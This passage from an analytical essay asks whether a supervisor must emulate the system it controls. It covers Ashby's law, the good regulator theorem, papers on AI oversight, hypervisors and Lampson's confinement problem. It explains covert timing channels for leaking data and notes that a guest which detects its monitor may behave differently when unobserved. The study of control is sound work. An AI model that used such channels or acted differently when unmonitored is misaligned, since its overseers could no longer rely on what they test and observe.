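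Ashby extended his law to tables with some repetition. If an outcome can appear up to $k$ times in a column, at least $r/(kc)$ outcomes remain. Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, write this as $V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$, where $K$ is the variety that passive buffering removes without any action by the regulator. They also warn that the popular version of the law, that a regulator always needs as much variety as its surroundings, is not true in general. In one of their examples, a bacterium has a small set of responses and its world has vastly more states, but most differences between those states don't affect whether it survives.

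The relevant number for the worker and supervisor is therefore how many differences in the worker's behaviour would, if the supervisor did nothing, change the outcome in a way that matters to the goal. A worker with 100 GB of memory may produce billions of such differences or only two.

### The good regulator theorem

The law of requisite variety concerns the number of responses a regulator has and doesn't specify what the regulator must know. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives an answer that sounds much closer to emulation. Conant and Ashby wrote that modeling the system had seemed to be one option among many, and that their theorem made it compulsory.

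In Conant and Ashby's setting, disturbances affect a system, and the system's events $S$ combine with the regulator's events $R$ to determine an outcome $Z$. At an airport, $S$ includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, $R$ is what happens in the control tower, and the disturbances include snow and mechanical emergencies. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy $H(Z)$ as small as possible. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a net. But entropy is low whenever the outcome is constant, even if that outcome is bad, so a control tower that turned away every flight would be optimal by this measure.

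The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator responds as a function of the system's state, so there is a mapping $h$ such that $R = h(S)$. To prove it, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response leading to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one leading to $z_2$. If it gave the response for the more common outcome more often, the outcomes would become more uneven and their entropy would fall. For example, two outcomes with equal chances have an entropy of 1 bit, while at 60 and 40 per cent they have 0.97 bits. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome from each state, so if it uses several responses in one state, they all lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them simplifies the regulator without changing the outcome, and leaves one fixed response to each state, which is the mapping $h$.

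Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because $h$ maps each state of the system to one of the regulator's actions. But $h$ can map any number of states to the same action. The mapping from messages to "deliver" or "discard" reduces $2^{8{,}000}$ possible messages to two responses, so nobody could recover a message from the response to it. If one response works equally well in every state, $h$ is constant, and a regulator that takes no input from the system counts as a model of it.

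An emulator must distinguish the worker's states and compute which state follows each one. The mapping $h$ only assigns a response to each state. It may assign the same response to different states, and it doesn't specify which state comes next. The theorem therefore doesn't support step 2 of the argument, although its title suggests that it does.

Conant and Ashby's remarks on timing are more useful for the question of control. They distinguish regulators that react to an error from those that react to its cause. A cow's brain can respond to a fall in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the temperature has to fall first. If someone blows icy air past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the brain's temperature rises without falling first. Regulation by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, but regulation by cause can in principle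 remove all of it. A supervisor regulates by error if it waits for recipients to complain about messages, and by cause if it holds each message until it has checked the address.

### The repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. He points out that a regulator that simply copies the system's state to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system. He also objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of that state, although the paper begins by describing a regulator that receives information only about the disturbances.

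Giving the regulator an input $X$ instead of the state deals with part of this. If $X$ contains enough information to work out $S$, the theorem still holds and now has some content, because the best simple regulator must respond the same way to any two inputs that imply the same state. If $X$ leaves some doubt about $S$, Wentworth changes the goal from low entropy to high expected utility, which is the average value of the results on some scale. The best response then depends only on the probabilities of the possible states given $X$. The regulator doesn't have to calculate those probabilities, as long as it behaves like one that does.

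Wentworth's main result gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator first receives $X$ and keeps only a summary $M$ of it. It then receives $Y$, which determines its task, and uses $M$ and $Y$ to choose a response. Wentworth assumes that the regulator responds optimally, that $M$ holds as little information as possible, and that the range of tasks is rich, meaning that whenever two inputs $X$ imply different probabilities for the system's state $S$, some task has a different best response under each. It follows that $M$ must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities $P(S \mid X)$. If $M$ were the same for two inputs that imply different probabilities, the regulator would fail at some task. Any further information in $M$ would be unnecessary, so the minimal $M$ leaves it out.

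Suppose a supervisor takes readings from a water tank in the morning and makes one decision in the afternoon. If the task is always to open a valve when the tank is probably more than half full, the supervisor needs to keep only one bit from the readings. If the task could depend on any water level and any degree of confidence about it, the supervisor has to keep the probability of every level. The tank is the same in both cases, so the range of possible tasks alone makes the larger model necessary.

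A supervisor with one fixed rule is like the first of these, however large the worker. But if the supervisor might have to enforce any rule about the worker's memory, and learned which one only after it had finished reading, it would need to retain far more than 1 MB. Even then, Wentworth's $M$ describes the worker's state at one time and need not reproduce the worker's later steps.

Other writers have mostly agreed with the criticism. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the 1970 theorem correct but trivial. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, regards it as simple and worth knowing, but says people still debate whether the 1970 paper proves what its title claims. Wentworth wasn't sure whether his treatment of imperfect knowledge would extend to regulators that minimise entropy, because the best response to one input may then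 depend on the responses to others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later gave a proof for that case.

### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a separate theorem in control engineering, the internal model principle, which does require a controller to reproduce dynamics found outside it. It covers linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes, and persistent disturbances, such as a steady push or a regular vibration. If a controller drives the error to zero despite such a disturbance, and continues to do so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, then it must receive the error as feedback and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

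Cruise control on a long, even hill is a simple case. Let $e$ be the car's speed minus the speed the driver has set, and let the hill slow the car at a constant rate $d$. With $u$ as the extra acceleration from the engine, the error changes at the rate

$$\dot e = u - d.$$

One obvious controller pushes in proportion to the error, $u = -ke$. Because it pushes only when there is an error, the car settles at a nonzero error, $e = -d/k$, where the push balances the hill. If the hill slows the car by 1 km/h every second and the controller adds 0.5 km/h per second for each km/h of shortfall, the car stays 2 km/h too slow for as long as the hill lasts.

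The remedy is to add a running total $x$ of past errors:

$$\dot x = e, \qquad u = -ke - mx.$$

While the car is too slow, the running total $x$ keeps changing and the push grows. The car settles only when $e = 0$, at which point $-mx$ equals $d$. With no error, $x$ obeys the rule $\dot x = 0$, which is also the rule for a constant slope. The controller now holds a copy of the hill's effect without having measured the hill. A running total isn't enough to cancel a vibration at a fixed frequency, so the controller then needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

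This result comes closest of those in this section to requiring emulation, because the oscillator in the controller has to run in step with the vibration at full speed. But it copies only the pattern of the disturbance as it affects the controlled quantity. The cruise control stores one number for the hill, even if the hill contains billions of stones. If a worker's demand for electricity repeats the same 24 hourly values each day, a controller can cancel the demand exactly by storing about 24 numbers, whatever the worker is computing. The controller would need something close to an emulation of the worker only if the disturbance reflected most of what went on in the worker's memory.

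Many goals also don't require exact cancellation. If the driver can tolerate an error of 0.1 km/h, the proportional controller can stay within that limit on this hill with $k = 10$ and no internal model. Specification control usually comes with such limits. A controller with no model must react more strongly to each error, which can make a real system unstable if its measurements arrive late.

### World models in capable agents

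In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent can pursue many different goals, its behaviour must contain a predictive model of its environment. This model consists of transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

Their proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever pays out 30 per cent of the time. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can reach by winning either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times in 100 pulls, and the agent must commit to one of these at the start. A competent agent bets on more than $k$ wins when $k$ is small and on at most $k$ when $k$ is large, switching at about $k = 30$. The experimenter can estimate the probability from this switching point without examining the agent's internals. Longer sequences of pulls make the estimate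 more accurate.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state in full, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent must also succeed at every goal in a large family of multi-step goals, with a probability close to the best possible. The theorem does not cover agents that aim only for the immediate next result. In related work, Richens and Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that agents that keep performing well under many kinds of change in their environment must have learned an approximate model of its causes and effects.

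One objection is that the proof derives the model from the agent's behaviour, which reveals little about how the agent stores it. A vast table of prepared choices would contain the same probabilities, although nobody would say it makes predictions. Wentworth pointed out this difference between behaving as if one had a model and storing one. For a supervisor, however, it matters more that the theorem, like Wentworth's, depends on a wide range of goals. The supervisor with a list of addresses has one goal and does not need to plan several steps ahead.

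Even a supervisor that met the assumptions wouldn't need to emulate the worker at full speed. A world model in Richens's sense is knowledge of the worker's transition rule, which defines what each processor instruction does. An emulator must also hold the worker's current state and keep applying the rule to it as fast as the worker does. A program embodying the rule might fit into the supervisor's megabyte, but the current state takes up 100 GB.

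### Requisite variety in AI oversight

Several papers from 2026 apply Ashby's law to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, state that complete control of an environment $E$ by a regulator $R$ requires $V(R) \ge V(E)$, where variety is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. They leave out the column condition, and without it the statement is false. For example, a server may crash in a million different ways, but a small device that restarts it whenever it stops answering can deal with all of them. The device has only two responses, waiting and restarting, but restarting returns the server to the same initial state after every crash.

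Wang and colleagues add a point that holds up better. They distinguish the variety of an agent's outputs from the variety of its internal states, and hold that the smaller of the two sets the limit. If the clock's regulator has 12 moves but can see only which half of the dial the hand is on, it can use only two of them, one for each half, so at least six final hours remain. The other ten moves don't help because the regulator can't tell when to use them.

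The most ambitious of these applications comes from Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, who want to make requisite variety a test that companies must pass before they deploy AI agents. They argue that the behavioural variety of agents grows combinatorially with their number, their tools and their autonomy, while a human's capacity stays fixed, so that unaided human oversight fails as a matter of mathematics. Their condition for adequate oversight is

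$$H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A \mid O),$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and $H(O)$ is the variety of the oversight system. But this condition can never fail. Its right-hand side is the mutual information of $A$ and $O$, the number of bits that each reveals about the other, and neither can reveal more about the other than its own entropy. Consider an overseer who approves everything. $H(O)$ is zero, and because the approvals reveal nothing about the agents, $H(A \mid O)$ equals $H(A)$. The condition reduces to $0 \ge 0$, so the overseer passes.

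Ashby's law does give a condition that an overseer can fail. If the goal tolerates at most $h$ bits of variation in the outcome, and the column condition holds, the overseer needs

$$H(A) - H(A \mid O) \ge H(A) - h.$$

The overseer supplies the mutual information, so it belongs on the larger side of the inequality. If the overseer approves everything, the mutual information on the left-hand side is zero, and the condition fails unless everything the agents might do already satisfies the goal.

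Telukunta and colleagues also give a practical version, $V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}$, which has to hold at the busiest moment. $G$ is the gain from aids such as automatic sorting, summaries and rules that send only exceptions to a person. An organisation can fail this test, but the result depends on how it measures variety. If a reviewer can distinguish 100 kinds of case and the agents produce 10,000, the required gain by simple counting is 100. In bits, the reviewer has 6.6 and the agents have 13.3, so the required gain is 2. Anyone using the formula for certification would have to choose the unit first, and then decide which differences in behaviour count. For example, a thousand agents may word their replies in many ways without affecting whether any of them made an unauthorised payment.

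*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) claims less for Ashby's law and makes a better case. It argues that a one-time audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents that choose their own paths, because the audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper calls this an application of the law and states that it is not a proof. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every audit, since one that ends by removing the agents' access to a payment system acts once but continues to limit them. More specifically, the paper argues that a legal requirement can guide a regulator only if someone makes it measurable, detects it through some channel, and connects it to a decision rule and an intervention. A record that doesn't show whether the agents met the requirement can't serve as that channel.

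*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* gives a more hopeful estimate of how much variety an overseer has to cover. It measures the diversity of an AI system's behaviour as $\log_2(1 + MS)$, where $M$ is the number of tasks and $S$ is the system's capability on a scale from 0 to 1. With a million tasks, raising $S$ from one half to its maximum adds only one bit, from about 18.9 to 19.9. After that, only a wider range of tasks can raise the figure, so the difficulty of oversight would depend mainly on what people let the system do. However, the formula is an assumption, as the paper acknowledges, and it counts about one kind of behaviour per task. A more capable system might find a hundred ways of doing the same task, some of them harmful, and the overseer would then have more to distinguish.

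The same paper considers an apparent exception to the law, experiments in which a weak AI model successfully trains a stronger one. It argues that this is teaching rather than guarding, because the weak model provides a signal for learning and doesn't have to cover everything the strong model might do. The distinction seems sound, since a teacher can improve a pupil's average performance and still miss the one harmful act that a guard would have to stop.

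Chin and colleagues distinguish a regulator's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do in operation. The formulas tend to obscure this distinction. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have a setting that prevents it from running at full power. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would also fail, however powerful the heater. Chin and colleagues hold that Ashby's law applies to effective variety, so a list of what a regulator can do can't establish that it has control.

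A human reviewer who can approve or reject each request has up to 1 bit of variety per decision. If the reviewer gets too many requests to read and approves 99 per cent of them, the entropy of the decisions falls to about 0.08 bits. This doesn't prove that the oversight is bad, because 99 per cent of the requests may be harmless. To find out, someone would have to check whether the rejections fall on the harmful requests, which the mutual information measures.

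In the good regulator theorem, Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest optimal regulator gives a fixed response to each state. Chin and colleagues take the theorem to show that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, one that captures every feature necessary for control, before it can judge the effects of its actions. That may be good advice for a government or a company with many changing goals, but it goes further than the proof allows. Telukunta and colleagues likewise cite the theorem as a requirement that overseers have a model of the agents. They recommend a modest model consisting of each agent's intended task, its permitted range of behaviour and a score for how far it has strayed.

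An overseer with too little variety can also reduce the worker's variety. Chin and colleagues observe that making a subordinate system serve a higher goal usually lowers its effective variety. For example, when a delivery company limits its drivers' discretion, they become easier to manage but less able to cope with a closed road. Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving each agent credentials for only the tools it needs and checking them at every call. The agent can still compute anything, but most differences in what it computes no longer affect anything outside it.

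## Virtual machines and control without emulation, from 1973

Operating systems have long limited what a program can affect without limiting what it can compute. For example, they give each program a share of the computer's memory and block its access to the rest. In the late 1960s, IBM extended this technique to operating systems themselves. A supervising program called CP-67 ran several of them on one 360/67 computer, each as if it had its own machine. Such a supervising program is called a virtual machine monitor, or hypervisor, and whatever runs under it is called a guest.

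In 1974 Popek, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Goldberg, at Honeywell and Harvard, worked out a condition under which a computer can host a virtual machine monitor. Their monitor has "complete control" of the machine's resources. By definition it does not emulate its guest, and it doesn't predict what the guest will do. If this counts as full control, step 1 of the argument is false.

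### Three requirements

Popek and Goldberg require equivalence, efficiency and resource control. Equivalence means that a program has the same effect under the monitor as on the bare machine, except for differences in timing and in how much memory or other resources it can get.

Efficiency means the processor executes a "statistically dominant subset" of the guest's instructions directly, without the monitor intervening. Popek and Goldberg note that this excludes traditional emulators, which interpret every instruction in software.

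Resource control means that a guest can use only the resources, such as memory and peripheral devices, that the monitor has explicitly allocated to it, and that the monitor can take them back under certain circumstances. A monitor that satisfies both conditions is in complete control.

### The machine and its traps

The model describes the computers of the time, such as the IBM 360 and DEC's PDP-10, in simplified form. The state of the machine has four components:

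$$S = (E, M, P, R).$$

$E$ is the contents of memory, which has $q$ cells. $M$ is the processor's mode, either supervisor or user. All instructions are available in supervisor mode, but only some in user mode. $P$ is the program counter, the address of the next instruction. $R$ is a pair of numbers $(l, b)$, where $l$ is the address where the current program's memory begins and $b$ is the number of cells it has.

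Whenever an instruction uses an address $a$, the hardware checks that $a$ is less than $b$ and then accesses cell $a + l$, if the machine has such a cell. With $l = 5{,}000$ and $b = 1{,}000$, address 20 leads to cell 5,020, and address 1,000 causes a trap. A program therefore cannot address memory outside its own.

A trap is a forced switch to another program. The processor saves the current mode, program counter and memory limits in cell 0 and loads new ones from cell 1. The monitor has already filled cell 1 with supervisor mode, the address of its own first instruction and access to all of memory. The instruction that caused the trap has no effect, so the monitor can control what happens instead.

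### Which instructions have to trap

An instruction is privileged if it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode. An instruction that does nothing in user mode isn't privileged, because without a trap the monitor doesn't run and can't respond.

Popek and Goldberg call an instruction sensitive if it could interfere with running a guest under the monitor. A control-sensitive instruction changes the mode or the memory limits. A behaviour-sensitive instruction gives a result that depends on the mode or on where the program sits in real memory. For example, the IBM 360/67 had an instruction that loaded a physical address, so a guest that used it would get a different result after the monitor moved the guest in memory. All other instructions, including ordinary arithmetic, are innocuous.

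Their main theorem is that a monitor can be built for such a machine if every sensitive instruction is privileged. The monitor keeps every guest in user mode, even a guest operating system written to run in supervisor mode, and records which mode the guest would be in on a machine of its own. The monitor consists of a dispatcher that runs after each trap, an allocator that hands out resources, and one short routine for each privileged instruction.

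Suppose a guest operating system has 1,000 cells starting at cell 5,000, and tries to give an application 100 cells starting at the guest's address 200. The instruction to change the memory limits causes a trap. The allocator checks that the request lies within the guest's 1,000 cells, sets the real limits to $(5{,}200, 100)$ and lets the guest continue. If the guest asks for 5,000 cells, the allocator can respond as a machine with only 1,000 cells would. In this method, known as trap-and-emulate, the monitor emulates only the rare instructions that trap.

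The PDP-10 fails the test because one instruction, JRST 1, is control-sensitive but doesn't trap in user mode. The *MIT PDP-10 'Info' file converted to Hypertext 'html' format by Henry Baker* describes JRST as an "unconditional jump instruction", and the number after it selects a variant. JRST 1 returns the processor to user mode, as an operating system does when it starts an application.

Under a monitor, the guest operating system is already in user mode when it executes JRST 1. The processor makes the jump and nothing else happens, so the monitor's record still shows the guest in supervisor mode. If the application then tries a privileged instruction, the monitor carries it out as it would for the operating system. On the bare machine, the attempt would have trapped to the operating system, which could have refused it. The monitor still controls the real memory, because the application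 can't get past the limits on the guest as a whole, but the guest operating system can no longer control its own application.

Popek and Goldberg's discussion of their theorem shows that its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, although the conclusion of their 1974 paper and *The Popek/Goldberg Theorem* (Bugnion, Nieh and Tsafrir, 2017) both describe them as necessary and sufficient. If an instruction's result depends only on the program's location, the monitor can occupy the top of memory and leave the guest where it would be on the bare machine. An instruction that lets a user program reduce its memory limits, but traps if the program tries to increase them, is also harmless even though it is sensitive and not strictly privileged.

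### The mapping between states

To prove equivalence, Popek and Goldberg define a translation $f$ from each state of the bare machine to a state of the machine with a monitor. If the monitor occupies the first $k$ cells, the translation moves the guest's memory up by $k$:

$$E'[i + k] = E[i], \qquad R' = (l + k,\, b).$$

The program counter stays the same, since addresses are relative to $l$, and the real mode becomes user. For every sequence of instructions $e$ on the bare machine, there must be a sequence $e'$ on the machine with a monitor such that

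$$f(e(S)) = e'(f(S)).$$

Running the program and then translating the state must give the same result as translating first and then running. For an innocuous instruction, $e'$ is the same instruction, because its effect doesn't depend on the mode or the location. For a sensitive instruction, $e'$ is the trap followed by the monitor's routine. If the equation holds for each instruction, it holds for any finite sequence by induction. The proof compares the two machines when they halt, because the monitor's routines may take many instructions to do the work of one.

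The monitor needs a correct routine for every privileged instruction, however strange. Popek and Goldberg show that one always exists by describing a table that lists the instruction's result for every possible state of the guest. This is only an existence proof, because the table would need more than $2^{64}$ entries even for a guest with 8 bytes of memory. They say much simpler routines are available in all real cases.

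The equation closely resembles the state-mapping definition of emulation. The processor and monitor together reproduce the bare machine's states under a fixed translation, but the monitor computes almost none of them. While the guest executes innocuous instructions, the processor updates the guest's states in the guest's own memory, and the monitor isn't running. The number of states in the guest therefore sets no minimum on the size of the monitor.

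Two further theorems extend the result. A monitor can run as a guest of another copy of itself if the machine satisfies the main condition and the monitor doesn't depend on timing. Each copy takes up memory, which limits how deeply they can be nested. On the 100 GB worker, 1 MB monitors could be nested 100,000 deep, leaving no room for anything else.

The other theorem covers machines like the PDP-10. A hybrid monitor interprets every instruction that the guest would have executed in supervisor mode and lets the processor run the rest directly, so it emulates the guest's operating system but not its applications. This works if every instruction that is sensitive in user mode is privileged. The PDP-10 can host a hybrid monitor because its JRST 1 instruction is sensitive only in supervisor mode.

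### Machines that didn't trap

Intel's x86 processors, the most widely used family, didn't meet the condition until Intel and AMD added extensions in 2005, according to *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*. One instruction that violated it, popf, can switch interrupts on or off in supervisor mode. In user mode it leaves that setting unchanged without trapping, so a monitor can't tell that the guest tried to change it.

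An interpreter would solve this, but Adams and Agesen, in *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization*, estimate that it may use hundreds of physical instructions for each guest instruction. Their company, VMware, used binary translation instead. Its monitor reads the guest operating system's code shortly before that code runs, copies most instructions unchanged, and replaces those that would cause trouble. Most application code needs no translation.

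The developers of another monitor, Xen, changed the source code of the guest operating system so that it calls the monitor wherever it would have used an instruction that fails to trap. Kiyanclar (2018), in *A Survey of Virtualization Techniques Focusing on Secure On-Demand Cluster Computing*, reports that Linux could run under Xen at a speed within 5 per cent of normal.

A monitor only has to intervene at particular instructions, even on processors that don't trap them. Translation and modified guests show that it can arrange this by changing the program. A hybrid monitor does have to interpret more of the guest on these processors, but that supports step 2 of the argument less than it might seem to.

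### What complete control leaves out

The 1974 model leaves out input and output, interrupts and limits on timing, which Popek and Goldberg expected others to add as extensions. It also doesn't treat the processor as a resource so, as they point out in a footnote, a guest could execute a halt instruction directly and stop the whole computer, including the monitor. They add that this would not be acceptable once several guests share the machine.

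A guest can also keep the processor indefinitely. The monitor runs only after a trap, and a guest that adds numbers in an endless loop never causes one. The monitor then cannot take back the memory it has allocated to that guest, even though it has complete control by definition. Practical monitors use a hardware timer that interrupts the guest at regular intervals, so they can suspend any guest and take back its resources.

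Even then, the monitor has only resource control. If it allocates a disk of medical records to the guest, the guest can falsify every record without violating any of the paper's conditions. Keeping the records accurate requires specification control, which complete control in Popek and Goldberg's sense doesn't provide.

The monitor's control is exact over the matters it covers. When a guest tries to change its memory limits, the monitor receives the instruction before it takes effect, just as the supervisor with the list of addresses receives each message before delivery, so it doesn't need to predict the attempt. This control holds for every possible guest, even one that acts like a contrary worker, because having a copy of the monitor's program doesn't help a guest reach a memory cell outside its limits.

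### Where the speed comes from

In Popek and Goldberg's model, the monitor uses the guest's own processor while the guest waits, so even a small monitor runs on hardware as fast as the guest's. Adams and Agesen found that handling one simple privileged instruction by trap-and-emulate took 2,030 cycles on a Pentium 4, or about half a microsecond at 3.8 billion cycles per second.

How much a monitor slows its guests depends mostly on how often it has to intervene. Adams and Agesen compared VMware's translating monitor with an experimental one that used Intel's new extensions. On a standard set of computing tasks, guests ran on average 4 per cent slower than the bare machine under the translating monitor and 5 per cent slower under the other. A program that did nothing but create and destroy 40,000 processes slowed down much more, because creating a process involves many operations that require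 the monitor. It took 6.0 seconds on the bare machine, 36.9 under the translating monitor and 106.4 under the one that used the extensions.

The hardware also checks addresses at full speed. If a third of the worker's instructions use memory, the hardware makes more than 300 million checks per second. The supervisor in the reference pair takes only 1 million steps per second, so it couldn't do this job even if each check took a single step. The checks must run at the worker's speed, but they require hardly any memory because they use only the two numbers in $R$, which take up 16 bytes at 64 bits each.

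Adams and Agesen's translating monitor normally used a processor feature that traps any attempt by the guest to reach the monitor's memory. The Intel processor in their tests lacked this feature for 64-bit programs. They therefore caution that the monitor failed Popek and Goldberg's resource requirement in these tests, although it ran nearly as fast as on AMD processors that had the feature.

### A slow supervisor on a separate machine

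Now suppose the monitor runs on the supervisor of the reference pair, and the worker keeps the hardware that checks addresses and traps. Let one worker instruction in 100,000 trap, and let each trap take 100 supervisor steps, including the time to read the saved state. At full speed, the worker produces 10,000 traps per second. Handling them takes $10{,}000 \times 100$, or 1 million steps, so the supervisor is exactly saturated. In general, it can keep up only if

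$$p \, c \, v_w \le v_s,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of instructions that trap, $c$ is the number of supervisor steps per trap, and $v_w$ and $v_s$ are the two speeds.

This calculation assumes that the worker always has another guest to run while one is waiting. A worker with a single guest runs for 100 microseconds between traps and waits 100 microseconds for the supervisor at each one, so it works at half speed and the supervisor is idle half the time. With one trap per million instructions, a single guest would run at about 91 per cent of full speed. By comparison, a monitor on the guest's own processor that spent 2,030 cycles on each trap would add only about 2 per cent to the running time at one trap per 100,000 instructions, if each instruction takes one cycle.

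A hostile guest that tries to overwhelm the supervisor by trapping at every instruction slows itself to about 10,000 instructions per second, because it can't continue until the supervisor has dealt with each trap. Other guests may have to wait too, unless the supervisor limits how many traps it will handle for each guest. A high trap rate slows the worker but doesn't let an instruction take effect without the supervisor's approval.

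The supervisor's memory may be a tighter limit. Modern computers usually use a table, instead of one pair of numbers, to record which pieces of memory a program may use. If each piece is 4 KB and each entry takes 8 bytes, a table for the worker's 100 GB takes up nearly 200 MB. The supervisor would have to keep the table in a part of the worker's memory that guests can't reach, or hand out memory in larger pieces, such as 1 GB each, which would need only 100 entries.

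The address check can fairly be counted as part of the supervisor, which then isn't slower than the worker, and a supervisor without any fast component can't do this job. But the fast component only adds and compares two numbers. It matches the worker's speed but not its memory, and step 3 of the argument requires both.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Controlling a program's resources doesn't by itself control what information it gives away. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a "service", a program that someone else owns, such as a tax program that a company rents by the hour. The customer can already prevent the service from reading or changing any other data, but the service may still calculate the tax wrongly or pass the company's figures to its owner. Unlike a wrong result, a leak generally leaves no evidence.

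Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places that the service can write to and another program can read, such as files. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry some information to the owner, but the amount billed could also encode part of the data. Covert channels are not meant for communication. For example, the service can vary how busy the computer is, and another program may notice the change in speed. Lampson points out that, with a suitable code, any nonzero effect can carry a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

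A service can leak data by varying how busy it is, using only the processor time that Popek and Goldberg's monitor gave it. The monitor can therefore have complete control of the resources while the data leaks.

Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, which means the service may not call any other program. He considers this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. The alternative is to confine every program the service calls, except those the customer trusts. The supervising program has to be one of the trusted ones, and its designers have to find and block every channel. Lampson thinks this is possible, but he doubts there is a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

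He proposes closing legitimate and covert channels by masking, which means the customer determines what goes into them. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can turn down the job if the amount is wrong. For covert channels, the supervising program makes the service's effect on the computer match what the customer has specified. It may have to slow the service down or make unnecessary disk accesses. If this is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

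A small supervisor can do some of this work. Suppose the worker runs jobs alone, each taking between one and ten seconds depending on confidential data, and outsiders can see only when the result arrives. If the supervisor releases every result exactly ten seconds after the job began, the arrival time reveals nothing. The supervisor needs only a clock and control of the output, and no information about the computation. But a five-second job now takes ten. If the supervisor instead releases each result at the next whole second, the average delay is only about half a second. That leaves ten possible arrival times, so each job can leak at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits through its timing.

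Masking resembles restoring a corrupted record from a backup, because one response gives the same outcome whatever the worker has done. It requires a complete list of the channels, which emulating the worker wouldn't supply. A perfect copy of the worker's states would show when the worker was busy, but not whether another program could measure the effect.

### Guri's perfect hypervisor

Popek and Goldberg's two exceptions, for timing and available resources, raise the question of whether a monitor could do without them. Guri (2025), in *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor*, argues that none can. He calls a hypervisor $H$ on a machine $\mathcal{M}$ perfect if every program $P$ shows the same observable behaviour at every step as on the bare machine, and also takes the same time to get there:

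$$T_H(P, n) = T_{\mathcal{M}}(P, n) \quad \text{for every program } P \text{ and every number of steps } n.$$

His first theorem is that no program running under a perfect hypervisor could detect it. This follows almost directly from the definition. A detector can use only the states and times it observes, and these are the same with or without the hypervisor, so its result must be the same too.

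His second theorem is that no machine with finite resources can have a perfect hypervisor. Suppose $H$ were perfect. A program can start a copy of $H$ on the bare machine, so it must also be able to start one under $H$. Another copy must be able to start inside that one, and so on. Each copy occupies at least $\mu_0 > 0$ memory, so $k$ copies occupy at least $k\mu_0$, which exceeds the machine's memory for large enough $k$. The next copy may then fail to start, which the guest can observe. If $H$ hides the shortage by compressing memory or faking the launch, the extra work takes time or changes something else the guest can observe.

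The problem with this proof is that the bare machine also runs out of memory. Suppose it has room for exactly ten copies of $H$. A program can then start ten copies on the bare machine before the next one fails, but only nine when it runs under $H$. The guest can observe a difference only because the outermost $H$ takes up a tenth of the memory, which makes the failure come one copy earlier.

A simpler program can detect the missing memory without any nesting. On the bare machine, it fills all the memory it doesn't occupy with random bits and then reads them back. When it runs under $H$, at least $\mu_0$ of that memory is unavailable. Random bits can't in general be compressed, so $H$ must either lose some of them or store them somewhere slower. The theorem is therefore correct if, as Guri assumes, every hypervisor uses some of the machine's memory, but it depends almost entirely on that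 assumption. If designers gave the hypervisor its own memory and circuits, which no program on the bare machine could use, the shortage would disappear and neither proof would apply.

Guri extends the result to emulators, sandboxes and other layers between programs and hardware, which goes too far for emulators. A new computer with ten times the memory of an old one can hold the old machine's entire memory and the emulator. If it is also fast enough, it can match the old machine's timing by waiting after each emulated step. The theorem covers a machine that is meant to provide a full-size, full-speed copy of itself while using some of its own memory for other work.

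Popek and Goldberg had already noted that the monitor takes up space, and suggested comparing the guest with a smaller machine of the same kind. They also said that memory limits how deeply monitors can be nested. Guri's theorem shows that some such exception is unavoidable under his premise, and it does not contradict their result.

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from engineering experience in *Compatibility is Not Transparency*. They argued that every monitor uses physical resources and disturbs timing, so a guest that tests for it can detect it. Hiding all timing differences would require simulating the hardware cycle by cycle, and they cited a slowdown of about 25,000 times for a simulator that does this. At that rate, the worker in the reference pair would execute 40,000 instructions per second. Falsifying the guest's clock would hide the delay only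 until the guest communicated with the outside, because any message from outside can serve as a clock.

A hypervisor that is perfect in Guri's sense also cannot control the programs it runs. If a program can erase a disk on the bare machine, a perfect hypervisor must let it erase the disk at exactly the same moment, because refusing or delaying the operation would be an observable difference. Any supervisor that controls anything is therefore imperfect by this definition, so the impossibility of a perfect hypervisor is not evidence against control.

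The theorem does matter for a supervisor that relies on secrecy. A guest that can detect the monitor might behave well under it and differently without it, so tests under the monitor could be misleading. Resource control doesn't depend on secrecy, because the hardware traps an address outside the limits whether or not the guest has detected the monitor.

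## Checking a faster machine's work, from 1977

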